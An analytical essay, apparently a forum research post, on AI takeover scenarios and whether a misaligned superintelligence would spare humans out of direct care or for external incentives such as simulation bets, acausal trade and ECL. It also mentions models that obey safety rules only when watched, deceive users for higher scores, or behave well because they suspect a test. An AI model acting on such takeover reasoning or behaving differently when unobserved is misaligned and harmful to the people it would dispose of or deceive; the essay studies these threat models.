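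Greenblatt pointed out that, unlike most goods, the same scan can be sold many times by the AI. A kind buyer would therefore not have to outbid a strange one, though the strange buyer could also get a copy. Giving the stored people a decent life would take a tiny fraction of the kind buyer's resources.

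## How to tell the two motives apart

An AI could keep people alive for centuries without anyone being able to tell why from its behaviour. Asking what would make it stop distinguishes the two motives. Direct care makes its treatment of humans depend on what happens to them and perhaps on what they want, while an external incentive makes it depend on whether other agents exist, what those agents want and what they would do in return. The distinction concerns what the motive depends on now, regardless of its origin.

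Evolution favoured kindness for its payoff, but people ended up caring about others directly. *Niceness is unnatural* calls kindness and compassion a "mere correlate of fitness", meaning that they arose because they happened to go along with leaving more descendants. Yet someone who looks after a sick stranger isn't trying to have more descendants, and wouldn't stop on learning that the effort made no difference to how many they had. The reverse can happen in an AI, which could spare humans for a payoff if training gives it beliefs about simulators that make mercy seem to be in its interest. Turchin's message to future AIs offers them selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity, but he recognises at the start that a benevolent AI may not need to read it.

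Mengzi, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, isolated direct concern by ruling out other motives. In his example, which *Imagining Yourself in Another’s Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern* discusses, someone suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well and feels alarm and compassion. The person isn't trying to win over the child's parents, gain a good name among the neighbours or avoid the sound of crying. Mengzi claims only that people have this momentary reaction, not that everyone would act on it, and he allows that people can harden themselves against it. An AI could likewise have real concern for humans that has little effect on what it does.

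### Six changes to the AI's situation

Suppose an AI has taken over, has so far spared humans for only one reason, and has not yet rewritten itself to make this permanent. We can then change one thing about the scenario and ask whether the AI still has that reason.

| What changes | Direct care | Simulation bet | Acausal trade | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI becomes certain that nobody will ever repay it | Remains | Gone | Gone | Remains while its choice is still linked to those of distant agents |
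| It becomes certain that its world is real | Remains | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| It adopts causal decision theory | Remains | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Another bidder offers more for a different outcome | Remains unless the offer outweighs the care | Gone | Gone | Changes only if the compromise changes |
| A stored brain scan would satisfy the payer equally well | Remains, as there is no payer | Only scans are safe | Only scans are safe | Only scans are safe, if distant agents accept them |
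| Another weak species takes the humans' place | Depends on whom the AI cares about | Depends on the simulators | Depends on the payers | Depends on distant agents' values |

ECL doesn't fit neatly in the first row because it never involved anyone rewarding the AI. An AI that practises it would lose its reason to spare humans only if it came to believe that no distant agent's choices were linked to its own, or that those agents could do nothing for its values. The incentive is still external. A commenter under *Acausal normalcy*, a forum post on acausal reasoning, argued that ECL implies a single best compromise between everyone's values. An agent's own values should then guide it only very slightly, since they are one sample among countless others, and whether it spares humans would depend almost entirely on what other agents value.

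An AI that learns its world is real loses only the simulation-based reason to spare humans. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi expects the AI to learn this gradually, because simulators would have less and less reason to model the universe in detail as the AI spread through it. The simulation-based reason could therefore last a long time. An AI that had already accepted a month's delay would gain at most one more star by killing people. If simulators offered 250 billion stars just for leaving people alive, the AI would spare them until it put the chance of being in a simulation below about one in 250 billion. But if the AI makes a binding commitment and no simulator appears with the reward, it has strong evidence that there are no simulators.

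Of the external incentives, only the simulation bet works on an AI that considers only the effects of its actions, so an AI that switched to this decision theory would lose the others. An AI that keeps thinking about decision theory could well change its view. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai said he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, his own proposal, though he knew of no specific approach that seemed better. Direct care doesn't depend on the AI's decision theory, because keeping people alive is an ordinary effect of its actions.

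An updateless AI also complicates the first two rows. It follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned which world it was in. Suppose it is certain that its own world is real but knows that simulators elsewhere reward AIs like it for mercy. It may go on sparing people, because its simulated counterparts follow the same policy and are given planets for it. The entry "Gone" therefore applies only to an AI that acts on its latest information. The updateless AI still doesn't care about people, and it would have killed them if the simulators had wanted that.

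A rival bid only partly separates the two motives, because a large enough offer can outweigh a faint preference too. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would refuse a few galaxies in exchange for killing them, but probably not a hundred. If the AI cares directly, the offer has to exceed what it would give up for people, whereas if it has only an external incentive, the offer just has to exceed the one for sparing them. Greenblatt's estimate for trade is conditional on nobody paying more for some other outcome. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as death, but he mentions that someone might pay an AI to harm humans in order to threaten those who care about them.

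The last row is more useful for identifying whom an AI cares about than which motive it has. Pseudokindness would extend to another weak species, such as intelligent crows, while an AI attached specifically to humans might do nothing for them. Wider concern also has a drawback for humans. A commenter under Greenblatt's post pointed out that if the AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, protecting them all would take far more resources, because it would have to preserve or untangle whole ecosystems. With external incentives, the result depends on who offers them. If crows had built the AI, then by Matolcsi's reasoning the most likely simulators would be descended from crows, and they would presumably want crows spared.

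### Living people, zoos and stored scans

The motive also affects what kind of life people would have. An AI that respected people's wishes might leave them free on Earth, or build shelters for them if it cared too little to leave the planet intact. Other kinds of goodwill offer no such protection. One participant in the 2023 discussion liked chickens and wished them well, but would not mind a future without any and would not trade one happy human for an infinite number of happy chickens. That goodwill does not depend on any outside reward, so it would last if rewards stopped, but it might not keep the chickens alive.

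With an external incentive, people get whatever the payer asks for. On top of his ten planets for living people (he offers only two for uploads), Matolcsi would pay up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that he approved of later and that its inhabitants didn't really object to. Suppose he scaled the basic offer up to cover a month's delay, so that 250 billion stars went to an AI that spared living people and 50 billion to one that kept only uploads. Physical survival would lose a real AI about 25 billion stars and uploading, at Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth, about 1.65 billion. Let *q* again be the AI's probability of being in such a simulation. Living people are the better choice for an AI with linear values if

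250*q* − 25(1 − *q*) > 50*q* − 1.65(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 10%. Between roughly 3% and 10%, the AI would scan everyone and use the Earth. Below 3% it would do neither. Matolcsi's preference for living people would therefore protect them only from an AI that took the simulation fairly seriously.

Greenblatt's later comments under his Redwood Research post suggest that this middle range may not exist. He said that gathering people for scanning would probably delay the AI about as long as gathering them into shelters. If scanning everyone also took a month, the AI would lose 25 billion stars either way and would have no reason to settle for the smaller reward.

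Another participant in that 2025 exchange doubted that buyers would want living humans. Some might offer more for a humanity that had stayed intact and had its own star system. Others might care about humans but prefer a pristine copy to people whose development had been stunted by millions of years in poor conditions. Many might only be curious, and a stored copy would satisfy them. The commenter compared this to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things.

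An AI that didn't yet know who its buyers were would also have a commercial reason to store people as scans. It could sell the scans to almost anyone and could always rebuild the solar system later. It would lose only the buyers who insisted on the original, without interruption, which the commenter thought was an oddly specific thing to want. Keeping people alive would limit the AI to selling to these buyers, whom the commenter called "the Very Specific Altruists", and other potential buyers, such as curious zookeepers, wouldn't bid against them.

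Greenblatt replied that he expected much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from someone who wanted to satisfy human preferences. Someone with that motive would naturally avoid doing things that people regarded as bad as death, at least until they had thought further. A rule like "don't upload people without their consent when they consider this to be death" seemed natural to him and would take few extra resources to follow. The commenter agreed that respect for boundaries was a more likely value than most, but expected aliens to respect human agency more like people respect the agency of trees than the agency of dogs. Even someone who meant well might build humans a pleasant zoo designed partly for some other purpose.

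The two also disagreed about consent. The commenter thought that most people who understood the choice might prefer a good life as an upload to a minimal life in a shelter. An AI might decide it knew what they would want after a month's thought and scan them without asking. But another participant pointed out that many religious people would prefer death to being uploaded and sold to an alien zoo. An AI that cared directly about humans might make this mistake too, but their refusal could give it a reason to stop, whereas an AI working for a buyer would stop only if the buyer cared about the refusal.

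Storage also means that people could stop living even if the AI never decided to kill them. A commenter suggested that an AI might keep everyone as paused uploads until it met aliens who valued them, and thought such a meeting so unlikely that the uploads would effectively be dead. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever restarts is dead, but he thought an AI with any motive at all to run uploads would run some, because doing so takes so few resources. An AI that cares about people already has such a motive. An AI keeping people to trade later has one only if its trading partners would give more for people who had been living in the meantime.

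An ECL agent might also leave people paused. The commenter on *Acausal normalcy* looked for actions that most moral outlooks could accept, and tentatively settled on reducing suffering wherever this didn't conflict with other values. Paused people don't suffer, so leaving them in storage could satisfy a compromise focused on suffering.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares allowed that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star if it was lucky. A reader asked why aliens were more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be so many kinds of aliens that a few could want this even if the average one didn't. That supports the idea that some aliens would buy humans, but it gives little evidence of how they would treat them.

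### Whether the reason comes in time

An AI that cares about humans because of its training already cares before a takeover begins. It doesn't have to discover anything about the universe first, so it can choose the less deadly of two plans that are otherwise about equally good. But Greenblatt thinks concern for humans would have to be among the AI's main priorities to prevent many of the deaths that a takeover might otherwise require. Acausal or simulation-based incentives could in principle be that strong, if someone offered enough.

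A simulation bet can also work early if the AI saw the argument in its training data, though Matolcsi expects the bet to prevent only killing that wouldn't help the AI take over.

Acausal trade may come too late, because a young AI may not yet be able to predict distant civilisations. Greenblatt's opponent in the 2025 exchange added that such an AI may not know whether acausal trade works. ECL may require less, because an AI can accept the argument without predicting any particular agent. But it still has to estimate what distant agents value before it can tell whether the compromise includes humans.

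Greenblatt thought it plausible that AIs would be clever enough for real acausal trade before their industrial growth required killing anyone. He cited *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AIs gain control gradually and kill most people only near the end, when doing so hardly affects their chances of success. He also thought an AI could expand at full speed until it was ready to move people into shelters. That would let it consider possible acausal trades while its factories grew, and it wouldn't need to reach a conclusion until further construction was about to make the Earth unliveable.

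If the AI still had no answer by then, it would lose little by waiting. At Ord's rate, each extra day puts about half a trillionth of its resources out of reach, which is roughly 800 million stars. Greenblatt's cautious guess for what evolved civilisations might offer in total was one part in 100 million, about 20,000 times what a day's delay loses. An AI with linear values that was open to acausal reasoning should therefore spend another day on the question if that day had more than about a one in 20,000 chance of revealing a real offer it would otherwise miss. Waiting doesn't help people whose deaths would make the takeover easier, because the AI can only wait if it has already won or is in no danger of losing, and by then it would have killed them.

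### An AI that keeps its rule after the reason has gone

Matolcsi's proposal is meant to produce a case that is hard to classify. An AI commits to sparing humans in the hope that a simulator will reward it, then later becomes certain that its world is real. It still leaves people alone, even though it no longer has any external incentive to do so.

Its current motive depends on how it rewrote itself. If it changed its goals so that it wanted people to be safe, it has direct care, even though it made the change because it expected to benefit. If it left its goals alone and added a prohibition, it would keep people alive in the first three rows of the table, as a caring AI would, but without caring about them.

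One way to tell the two motives apart is to imagine offering the AI a safe way to delete its rule to spare humans. A caring AI would refuse because it could foresee what would happen to people afterwards. An AI that still wanted only paperclips would accept if its rule allowed this, so the rule has to forbid its own removal and apply to every successor the AI builds. A caring AI would also keep sparing humans after the rule expired. Matolcsi asks for at least a billion years, and an AI that wanted only paperclips and was bound for exactly that long could use the planet once that term ended.

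In the comments on his post, Wei Dai and Anthony DiGiovanni discussed why an agent would want to bind itself at all. DiGiovanni used a well-known example in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and gives him a lift only after predicting that the traveller will pay in town. Once at the cash machine, the traveller would be better off keeping the money, but in the desert he would have liked to be unable to keep it. Wei Dai found it puzzling that someone who knows less should overrule their later, better-informed self if both care only about the one real world. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives because they are in different positions.

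The bound AI is like the traveller at the cash machine. It has learned that its world is real, and without the rule it would act on that knowledge. People's survival now depends on whether the AI rewrote itself properly when it was much less capable, rather than on what it wants or how any simulator would reward it.

### An AI that learned to fear simulators

Training can also produce an external incentive. Some of this might happen by accident, since the training data includes writing about simulated worlds, watchful gods and Matolcsi's offer. Developers could also do it on purpose. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems a constructed worldview called Simulation Theology. The paper starts from the concern that leading models follow safety rules under supervision and break them when they think nobody is watching. It draws on forensic psychology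 for the idea that religious or similar beliefs can reduce antisocial behaviour among people with psychopathy, because they come to feel constantly watched and certain of punishment.

If such a worldview restrains people, it doesn't do so by giving them compassion. An AI trained this way would get its restraint from its developers and from human ideas, as it might get direct care, but the restraint would still depend on a belief about someone else. If the AI came to believe that nobody was watching, it would have no reason left to hold back. It might also find out that its developers had invented the worldview to control it, especially if it could read Habdank's proposal.

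During training, an AI learns to predict which actions people will reward. Matolcsi says that working out what simulators want is a similar problem, but harder because the AI has never met them. An AI that wanted its trainers' approval could therefore come to seek imagined simulators' approval out of habit, without ever deciding to bet on being in a simulation.

While the belief lasts, this AI might behave exactly like one that cares about people. Gentleness produced by training is therefore not enough to show that a model cares. An experimenter would have to change the model's beliefs about observers and see whether it stayed gentle. If it stayed gentle even when it was sure that neither developers nor simulators were watching, the habit would have become independent of the belief that produced it, much like the bound AI's rule.

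### An AI with a golden-rule habit

An AI might also have picked up the habit of treating weaker agents as it would like stronger ones to treat it. It could follow this habit out of any of the motives in the table.

One participant in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* described a rule that is plainly direct care. Under this rule, doing right by someone means doing what they would mean by "doing right by me". The rule is a way of finding out what others want, and it would make sense even for the most powerful being in existence. An AI could instead follow the rule because its own mercy is evidence that stronger agents elsewhere are merciful, which is close to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), or because it suspects that a stronger agent is running its world.

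Matolcsi considers the last possibility for people, asking whether we should behave differently if we are probably in a simulation. His only guess about what the simulators might value is ordinary morality, including the golden rule. He wonders whether people should be especially nice to young AIs, whose descendants might be the simulators, but he already thinks we have obligations to those AIs. He concludes that the argument doesn't really change how we should act. Someone watching him be kind to an AI could not tell whether he was acting out of decency or caution, and he might not be sure himself.

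Telling the AI that no stronger agent exists anywhere would distinguish these versions. If it still treated people as it would want to be treated, its habit would be a form of direct care. But the habit may never have had a definite reason. Habryka pointed out in the exchange with Matolcsi that people don't naturally follow causal decision theory, as their reactions to threats show. Someone who refuses to give in to a bully usually hasn't worked out that a reputation for refusing is useful. Similarly, an AI could be disposed to treat weaker agents fairly without having settled whether it expects something in return. It might settle that only when circumstances forced it to, and it could go either way.

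The safety of the golden rule also depends on what the AI wants for itself. An AI that wouldn't mind being paused for a million years, or having its preferences rewritten, might do the same to people and see nothing wrong with it. To avoid this, it has to consider what people want rather than what it would want in their place.

An AI might also spare humans because it promised to, which is a third motive. *Honorable AI* describes a scenario in which people ask a new AI to promise that, if they give it access to the outside world, it will stop anyone from building a rival for a thousand years while interfering with human life as little as possible. It would then leave for its own half of the universe. By then nobody could force it to keep the promise. If it did so anyway, it would be acting without expecting anything in return, but not necessarily because it cared about people. If humans released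 it from the promise, an AI that cared only about honouring it would have no further reason to spare them, while an AI that cared about people still would.

### How far the reasons can be separated

Christiano doubts that the motives can be separated cleanly. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had suggested together that AIs might care a little, that surviving humans might simulate AIs and reward the kind ones, and that ECL might be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. In the later discussion of pseudokindness, he said he thought reasons based on decision theory were more important than an AI's own kindness, as far as the two can be distinguished. He had no strong view on whether ECL or acausal trade mattered more. He found both hard to separate from vaguer facts about the AI's psychology, and thought that "it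 all tends to interact".

The tests show that the reasons are different in principle, since each can disappear while the others remain. They don't show how much each contributes in an AI that has several. Suppose sparing people uses 15 trillionths of an AI's resources, about what it would lose from a month's delay. The AI would give up 10 trillionths out of care and another 10 for a reward it expects from a simulator, so it spares them. If it became certain that its world was real, or if it stopped caring, the remaining motive would be too weak and people would die. Each test would suggest that the motive it removed was the reason people had been alive. If each motive were instead worth 20 trillionths, either would be enough alone. Removing one would change nothing, so each test would suggest that the motive it removed didn't matter.

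Even this simple addition assumes that the amounts stay fixed when something else changes, and Christiano's remark suggests they might not. An AI with some concern for people might be more willing to accept a doubtful argument for acausal trade because it likes the conclusion. An AI that reasoned about distant agents for long enough might come to value the compromise for its own sake, much as people came to value the kindness that evolution gave them. If the original reason were then removed, the AI would still value the compromise to some degree, depending on how long it had been thinking that way.

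Nobody could run most of these tests on a real AI. We probably can't make a capable model certain that nobody will ever reward it for sparing people while leaving its other beliefs unchanged, and a model that suspects a test has a new reason to behave well. The tests are more useful for checking arguments than for examining AIs. If someone claims that an AI would spare people, we can ask which facts would have to change for it to stop sparing them.

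## Arguments that fail when the two motives are blurred

An AI that is indifferent to humans can still have a reason to keep them alive if someone else will give it something in return. Several well-known arguments about AI takeover leave out this incentive or treat it as a weak form of kindness. People often respond to a point about direct care with one about external incentives, or the reverse.

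### The 2023 exchange between Soares and Christiano

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI with no feelings about humans would kill them. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. The AI is indifferent to humans.
2. It can achieve its goals better with more resources, and humans and their surroundings contain resources.
3. So leaving humans alive does nothing for its goals. *(faulty step)*
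4. So it kills them.

An indifferent AI might want something that it can get only by keeping humans alive. If aliens would trade a galaxy for a living humanity, an AI that wanted only paperclips should keep people alive and turn the galaxy into paperclips. In the post, Soares discusses trade only with the humans themselves. He says a capable AI would take you apart once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. That is a good reply to someone who hopes to sell the AI their labour, but it fails when a buyer wants the humans themselves and won't accept a replacement.

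Christiano replied that Soares had ignored the crux, which was whether an AI would care about humanity a tiny amount. He then gave two kinds of reason to think it might, barely separating them. The psychological reason was that preferences form messily, so an AI could easily end up with a slight preference about the civilisation that built it. The decision-theoretic reasons included rewards from surviving humans and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He wrote that ECL seemed sufficient for an AI "to care a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. But an AI moved by ECL may have no preference of its own about humans, and "care" is a misleading word for its attitude.

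Soares then described the whole thread as an attempt to discuss whether the AI cares. He grouped three "galaxy-brained" (too clever to be sensible) reasons why it might care to some tiny degree: strange decision theory, aliens who want to buy stored brain scans, and caring by chance. He said none of them affected what an utterly indifferent AI would do. He was right about caring by chance, because an AI that cares isn't indifferent. But alien buyers and decision theory could both give an utterly indifferent AI a reason to spare people.

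Soares added a line restricting his post to an AI "truly indifferent to humanity". Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI who agreed with Christiano "approximately in full", replied that this excluded small preferences about humans, but not the value of humans for trade and science, or the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. The scientific value fits neither motive, since an AI might study humans for its own purposes even if no other agent existed, though scans might be enough for that.

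| Claim in the thread | What it concerns | How Soares answered there |
|---|---|---|
| Killing humans gains an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources | The price of sparing | Gave no figure of his own |
| Most plausible minds would care slightly, one way or the other | Direct care | Thought slight care for something like humans moderately likely, but expected the AI to build a facsimile |
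| Surviving humans could simulate AIs and reward the kind ones | External incentive | Mentioned distant simulations as one possible fate, without arguing about them |
| ECL would give the AI a slight reason | External incentive | Said it had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him, and left the argument for later |
| Aliens might buy stored brain scans | External incentive | Agreed that this was plausible, but still counted the destruction of everyone's bodies as death |
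| Humans might be useful for trade or science, and other powerful beings might react | Mostly external incentive | Did not reply |
| Rival AIs might kill humans while fighting one another | Neither motive | Doubted that such fights would last long |

Another commenter answered Shulman's last objection by quoting Soares's 2022 essay on decision theory, so Soares did have arguments about rewarding an AI for sparing us, but he hadn't made them in this post. He acknowledged that "we'll likely all die" also requires showing that the AI won't care about us, but he didn't mention that it requires showing that nobody will reward the AI for sparing us.

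Shulman had another reason for wanting the claim stated exactly, which was that he thought most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. In his view, telling them they will almost certainly die, if that is false, would be like a climate activist saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He suspects that most people who say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones would find on reflection that they were mistaken.

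### Rebuttals aimed at the wrong motive

Soares told readers who expected an AI to care slightly to look up two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The fragility of value is the claim that human values have many parts, and that a future optimised for a set with even one part missing could be worthless to us. Both count against direct care, but it is easy to stretch them further:

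1. An AI whose values are slightly wrong will create a world that people would hate.
2. A misaligned AI's values will be at least slightly wrong.
3. So a misaligned AI will have no reason to keep people alive and well. *(faulty step)*

An AI can spare humans for a reward without having good values. It does have to understand what the other party wants, which Soares doesn't expect to be hard for a superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis supports this point, since it allows for a brilliant AI that wants only paperclips, and such an AI has good reason to accept paperclips in exchange for leaving people alone. One commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI's concern for "something about humans" might coincide with keeping them alive at low intelligence but not at very high intelligence. A simulator who checks whether people are still alive and rewards the AI only if they are doesn't rely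 on that connection.

*Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness has many details, which would be different in a very different mind. Power might also corrupt such a mind in some unfamiliar way and lead it to turn on the people who had relied on its kindness. If kindness depends on so many accidents, alien civilisations may lack it too, and fewer of them would give anything to save us out of goodwill. This weakens one kind of external incentive, but it has little effect on the hope of help from humans in other branches, who share most of our history.

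The reverse mistake starts from doubts about distant agents:

1. Trade with agents who can't communicate probably doesn't work.
2. Aliens and simulators probably have no special interest in humans.
3. So only a far-fetched hope remains that people would survive a takeover. *(faulty step)*

The commenter who quoted Soares's 2022 essay added that relying on helpful aliens amounts to giving up. That remark was explicitly about decision theory and other powerful beings. A reader who applied it to every reason for survival would dismiss Christiano's argument about messy preferences without answering it.

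Habryka kept the two motives apart in the later discussion of pseudokindness. He argued that concern for existing weak creatures would not last in a much smarter mind, but in the same comment he called the case from game theory and acausal trade stronger. He added that this case needs humans to have some chance of solving alignment, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain with. Christiano also kept them apart there. He set acausal trade and ECL aside because he wanted to discuss kindness to the powerless, and an AI that trades with humans is dealing with someone who has power.

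### Yudkowsky's billionaire

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is Yudkowsky's reply to people who favour building AI as fast as possible and argue that superintelligences will have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. He answered that Bernard Arnault will not give you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

Some readers took this as a claim that Arnault is mean, and pointed out that he has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.06% of that fortune. In an addendum, Yudkowsky said he meant the analogy much more narrowly. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would be very unlikely to buy any particular one, because his money would run out before he had bought three billion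 of them.

The $77 example shows that a low price is not itself a reason to pay, so it bears on neither motive. Arnault could still spend the $77 because he wants to, which would be direct care, or because someone will give him more than $77 in return, which would be an external incentive.

The essay also discusses one external incentive, trade with humanity. Yudkowsky compares this to getting the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo. For the sale to work, you must have an Oreo, it must be worth more than $77 to Arnault, and he must be unable to get one for less elsewhere. The plan fails on the last condition, because Arnault can buy Oreos for much less from other sellers.

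He then shows what the economists' argument for trade does prove. In his example, one country makes ten hotdogs in six hours and fifteen buns in four. A less productive country needs ten hours for either batch. Working alone, the first country needs 26 hours to make 30 of each, and the second needs 50. If the first makes all the buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, it needs 25 hours and the second needs 45. Both gain, but a superintelligence could instead take the less productive country's land and build something that makes hotdogs faster.

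As an argument about whether humans survive, the essay comes to this:

1. A superintelligence won't give up even a little of its income for something it doesn't want.
2. It doesn't want humans to survive.
3. Humans can't sell it anything worth more than the sunlight they use.
4. So it has no reason to spare them. *(faulty step)*

The argument omits the premise that nobody else will give the AI a reason to spare humans. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay under another title, one participant defended its narrow scope. Yudkowsky's wider case has three parts: people will build a superintelligence, it won't value humans for their own sake, and it will kill them. The essay defends only the step from the second to the third. On that reading, the possibility that an AI might care a little is no objection, because the essay assumes that it doesn't.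 But external incentives then matter even more, since they are the main reason an AI that places no value on humans might still spare them.

Another participant complained that the essay contained no real argument that AIs wouldn't trade with humans. A defender replied that anyone could fill one in. The argument would be that advanced technology would make it easier to take humans apart than to trade with them, and that no other AI around at the time would both be a valuable trading partner and care about humans. The second condition comes close to the missing premise, but it covers only rival AIs on Earth, not aliens, simulators or other branches.

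Several commenters proposed better analogies, mostly about direct care. In one, you founded a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it up until it earned $170 billion. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, but granted that a superintelligence might not. In this analogy you are asking to keep something you already have, and people usually feel more strongly about taking that away than about refusing a random request. A superintelligence without that feeling would treat the two requests alike.

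A sceptic in the same thread imagined a later AI refusing because humans were only one of a great many predecessors, each of whom would want its own Earth. This is a good objection to direct care, since helping every group with an equal claim could use up the AI's resources. It doesn't work against payment, because if a buyer offers more for living humans than the AI gives up by sparing them, the AI gains from the trade however many other groups want help. Those groups compete with us only if someone offers to pay for them too and the AI can't accept both offers.

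Yudkowsky also complains that his opponents keep changing the subject. When he shows that an AI won't give up sunlight for no reason, they say it will love us like parents. When he argues that it won't love us, they say the solar system is large. He is right that size can't replace a motive, but a weak motive and the small fraction of resources needed to spare humans are two premises of a single argument, and each may be useless without the other. He asks why anyone who thinks an AI will care about humans needs the solar system to be large, given that 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight reaching the Earth, would keep everyone's bodies running. An AI that loved people dearly might provide that much even if the Earth were all it had, but one that reserved only a trillionth of its resources for them would need far more than the Earth before that share could keep them alive.

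### How "care" changes its meaning

Yudkowsky's essay prompted another forum participant to reprint much of the 2023 exchange in September 2024 and ask for the best arguments for and against an AI being slightly "nice". The participant later explained that "nice" meant spending a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources on beings too weak to be useful trading partners, when the AI doesn't benefit directly, which is very nearly direct care. One of the answers was Matolcsi's argument about simulations and acausal trade, in which the AI spares humans because it expects to benefit. That was a reasonable answer to whether people will survive, but it doesn't show that the AI would be "nice" in the participant's sense.

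The same confusion can turn a bare reason to spare people into a promise about how the AI will treat them:

1. The AI has a reason to keep humans alive.
2. So it cares about them a little. *(faulty step)*
3. So it will respect their wishes, at least where that takes few resources. *(faulty step)*

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared humanity to an inherited work of art. It takes up space worth about a dollar a year, but the owner keeps it in case someone eventually offers far more. The owner may find it hideous, and has no reason to object if the buyer wants it cut down to fit a smaller frame.

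It is just as risky to assume that an AI that cares about people will respect their wishes, as Soares argued about pseudokindness. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that whatever makes an AI care a little about people must not also make it care a lot about some distorted version of them, or the AI might lock everyone in a pleasure dome. Someone else was more troubled by writers who say that AIs may keep people alive but barely mention the possibility of lives worse than death. Anyone who reads "the AI has a reason to keep us alive" as "the AI is somewhat kind" is likely to miss that possibility.

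An AI can care about people a little and still let them die. One commenter imagined an AI willing to spend $1 on your survival. That may be plenty while the AI leaves the Earth alone. But $1 no longer buys your survival once the AI's industry starts dismantling the planet, because air, food and a protected place to live become complicated manufactured goods.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people will probably survive with little control over the future, but free to enjoy any quality of life that fairly small resources allow. It suggests this might follow if AIs give humanity's welfare at least "a slight endorsement", provided that helping requires them to give up only matter and computing power, and sharing better technology is no extra sacrifice. The argument depends on what "endorsement" means. If the AI values human welfare itself, even slightly, it has a reason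 to hand over cures for diseases, since it loses almost nothing by doing so. If it is keeping people for a distant buyer, it has that reason only if the buyer wants them healthy. An external incentive could therefore support the prediction that people survive without supporting the prediction about their quality of life.

Examples can blur the motives too. To argue that an AI might spare humans for the sake of its reputation, a commenter asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. Most of us assume that he wouldn't do it even in secret, so the example is persuasive because we expect him to love his mother, while the argument is about reputation. A fairer version would replace the mother with a former business partner whom Arnault had never liked and no longer needed. Other billionaires might still trust him less if he betrayed that partner, but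 it is no longer obvious that he would refuse.

A commenter replying to the 2024 request made a similar comparison to prisoners, who can be very polite to one another because it is dangerous to quarrel with someone they will live beside for years. The commenter distinguished this from liking one another. A critic answered that it gives an AI a reason to be polite to other AIs, which can hurt it, but not to humans, who can't. Humans would benefit only if some powerful third party cared what happened to them. The critic doubted that aliens would side with humans just because humans had built the AI. When people hear a story about a created species overthrowing its makers, they usually take sides based on how the two treated each other. This objection correctly addresses incentives rather than care, because it questions whether anyone would reward or punish the AI.

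### What could strengthen each motive

The friendliness of present AI models often comes up when people discuss survival after a takeover. It is evidence about direct care, although weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. The mistake is to let it count for everything at once:

1. Developers have trained today's models to treat people kindly.
2. So at least one reason for a future AI to spare humans may be getting stronger.
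3. Trade with distant agents is also a reason to spare humans, so the case for trade is getting stronger too. *(faulty step)*

Training a model on Earth doesn't create aliens, make simulators more generous, or give humans in other branches more galaxies to offer. Conversely, a promise by future humans to reward merciful AIs can give a ruthless AI a reason to spare people without making it less ruthless.

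| What people might do | Effect on direct care | Effect on external incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Train AIs to respect people's wishes | Could strengthen it, if the preference lasts | Little |
| Train AIs to take acausal trade or ECL seriously | Little | Could strengthen them, if someone wants humans spared |
| Promise that future humans will reward AIs for mercy | None | Could strengthen them, if the AI believes the promise |
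| Make it likelier that humans keep control of AI | None, unless the methods also change how AIs are trained in the cases that fail | Leaves successful humans with more to offer |
| Reduce competition between AIs | None, but lowers the price of sparing | None, but lowers the price of sparing |

Training may change how an AI responds to external incentives by influencing how it reasons. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* argues for work on what AIs would be like if humans lost control of them. It focuses partly on how such AIs would treat aliens, and it also mentions "weird acausal reasons" for wanting AIs from Earth to behave well towards distant agents. An AI trained to be a cooperative partner in that sense might accept an offer that another AI would ignore. But someone would still have to make the offer, and it would have to concern humans. Friendliness in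 conversation wouldn't show that a model had this disposition, so researchers would have to study how it reasons about agents it can't affect.

Friendly models could also be slight, indirect evidence about trade. If they suggest that alignment is easier than people feared, humans probably succeed in more branches and have more to offer. Suppose someone had believed that surviving humans could offer an AI only about 1/150,000 of what it loses by waiting a month. If today's models persuaded this person to double their estimate of the share of branches where humans survive, the offer would still be only 1/75,000 of what the AI loses. They would have to become far more optimistic about alignment before they changed their mind about trade. And if an AI has already taken over, that is evidence that alignment is harder and that humans succeed in fewer branches.

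Bad behaviour by current models is equally weak evidence against acausal trade. A model that deceives its users to get a higher score may care little about them, but it clearly responds to rewards. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it would respond to a reward from a distant civilisation.

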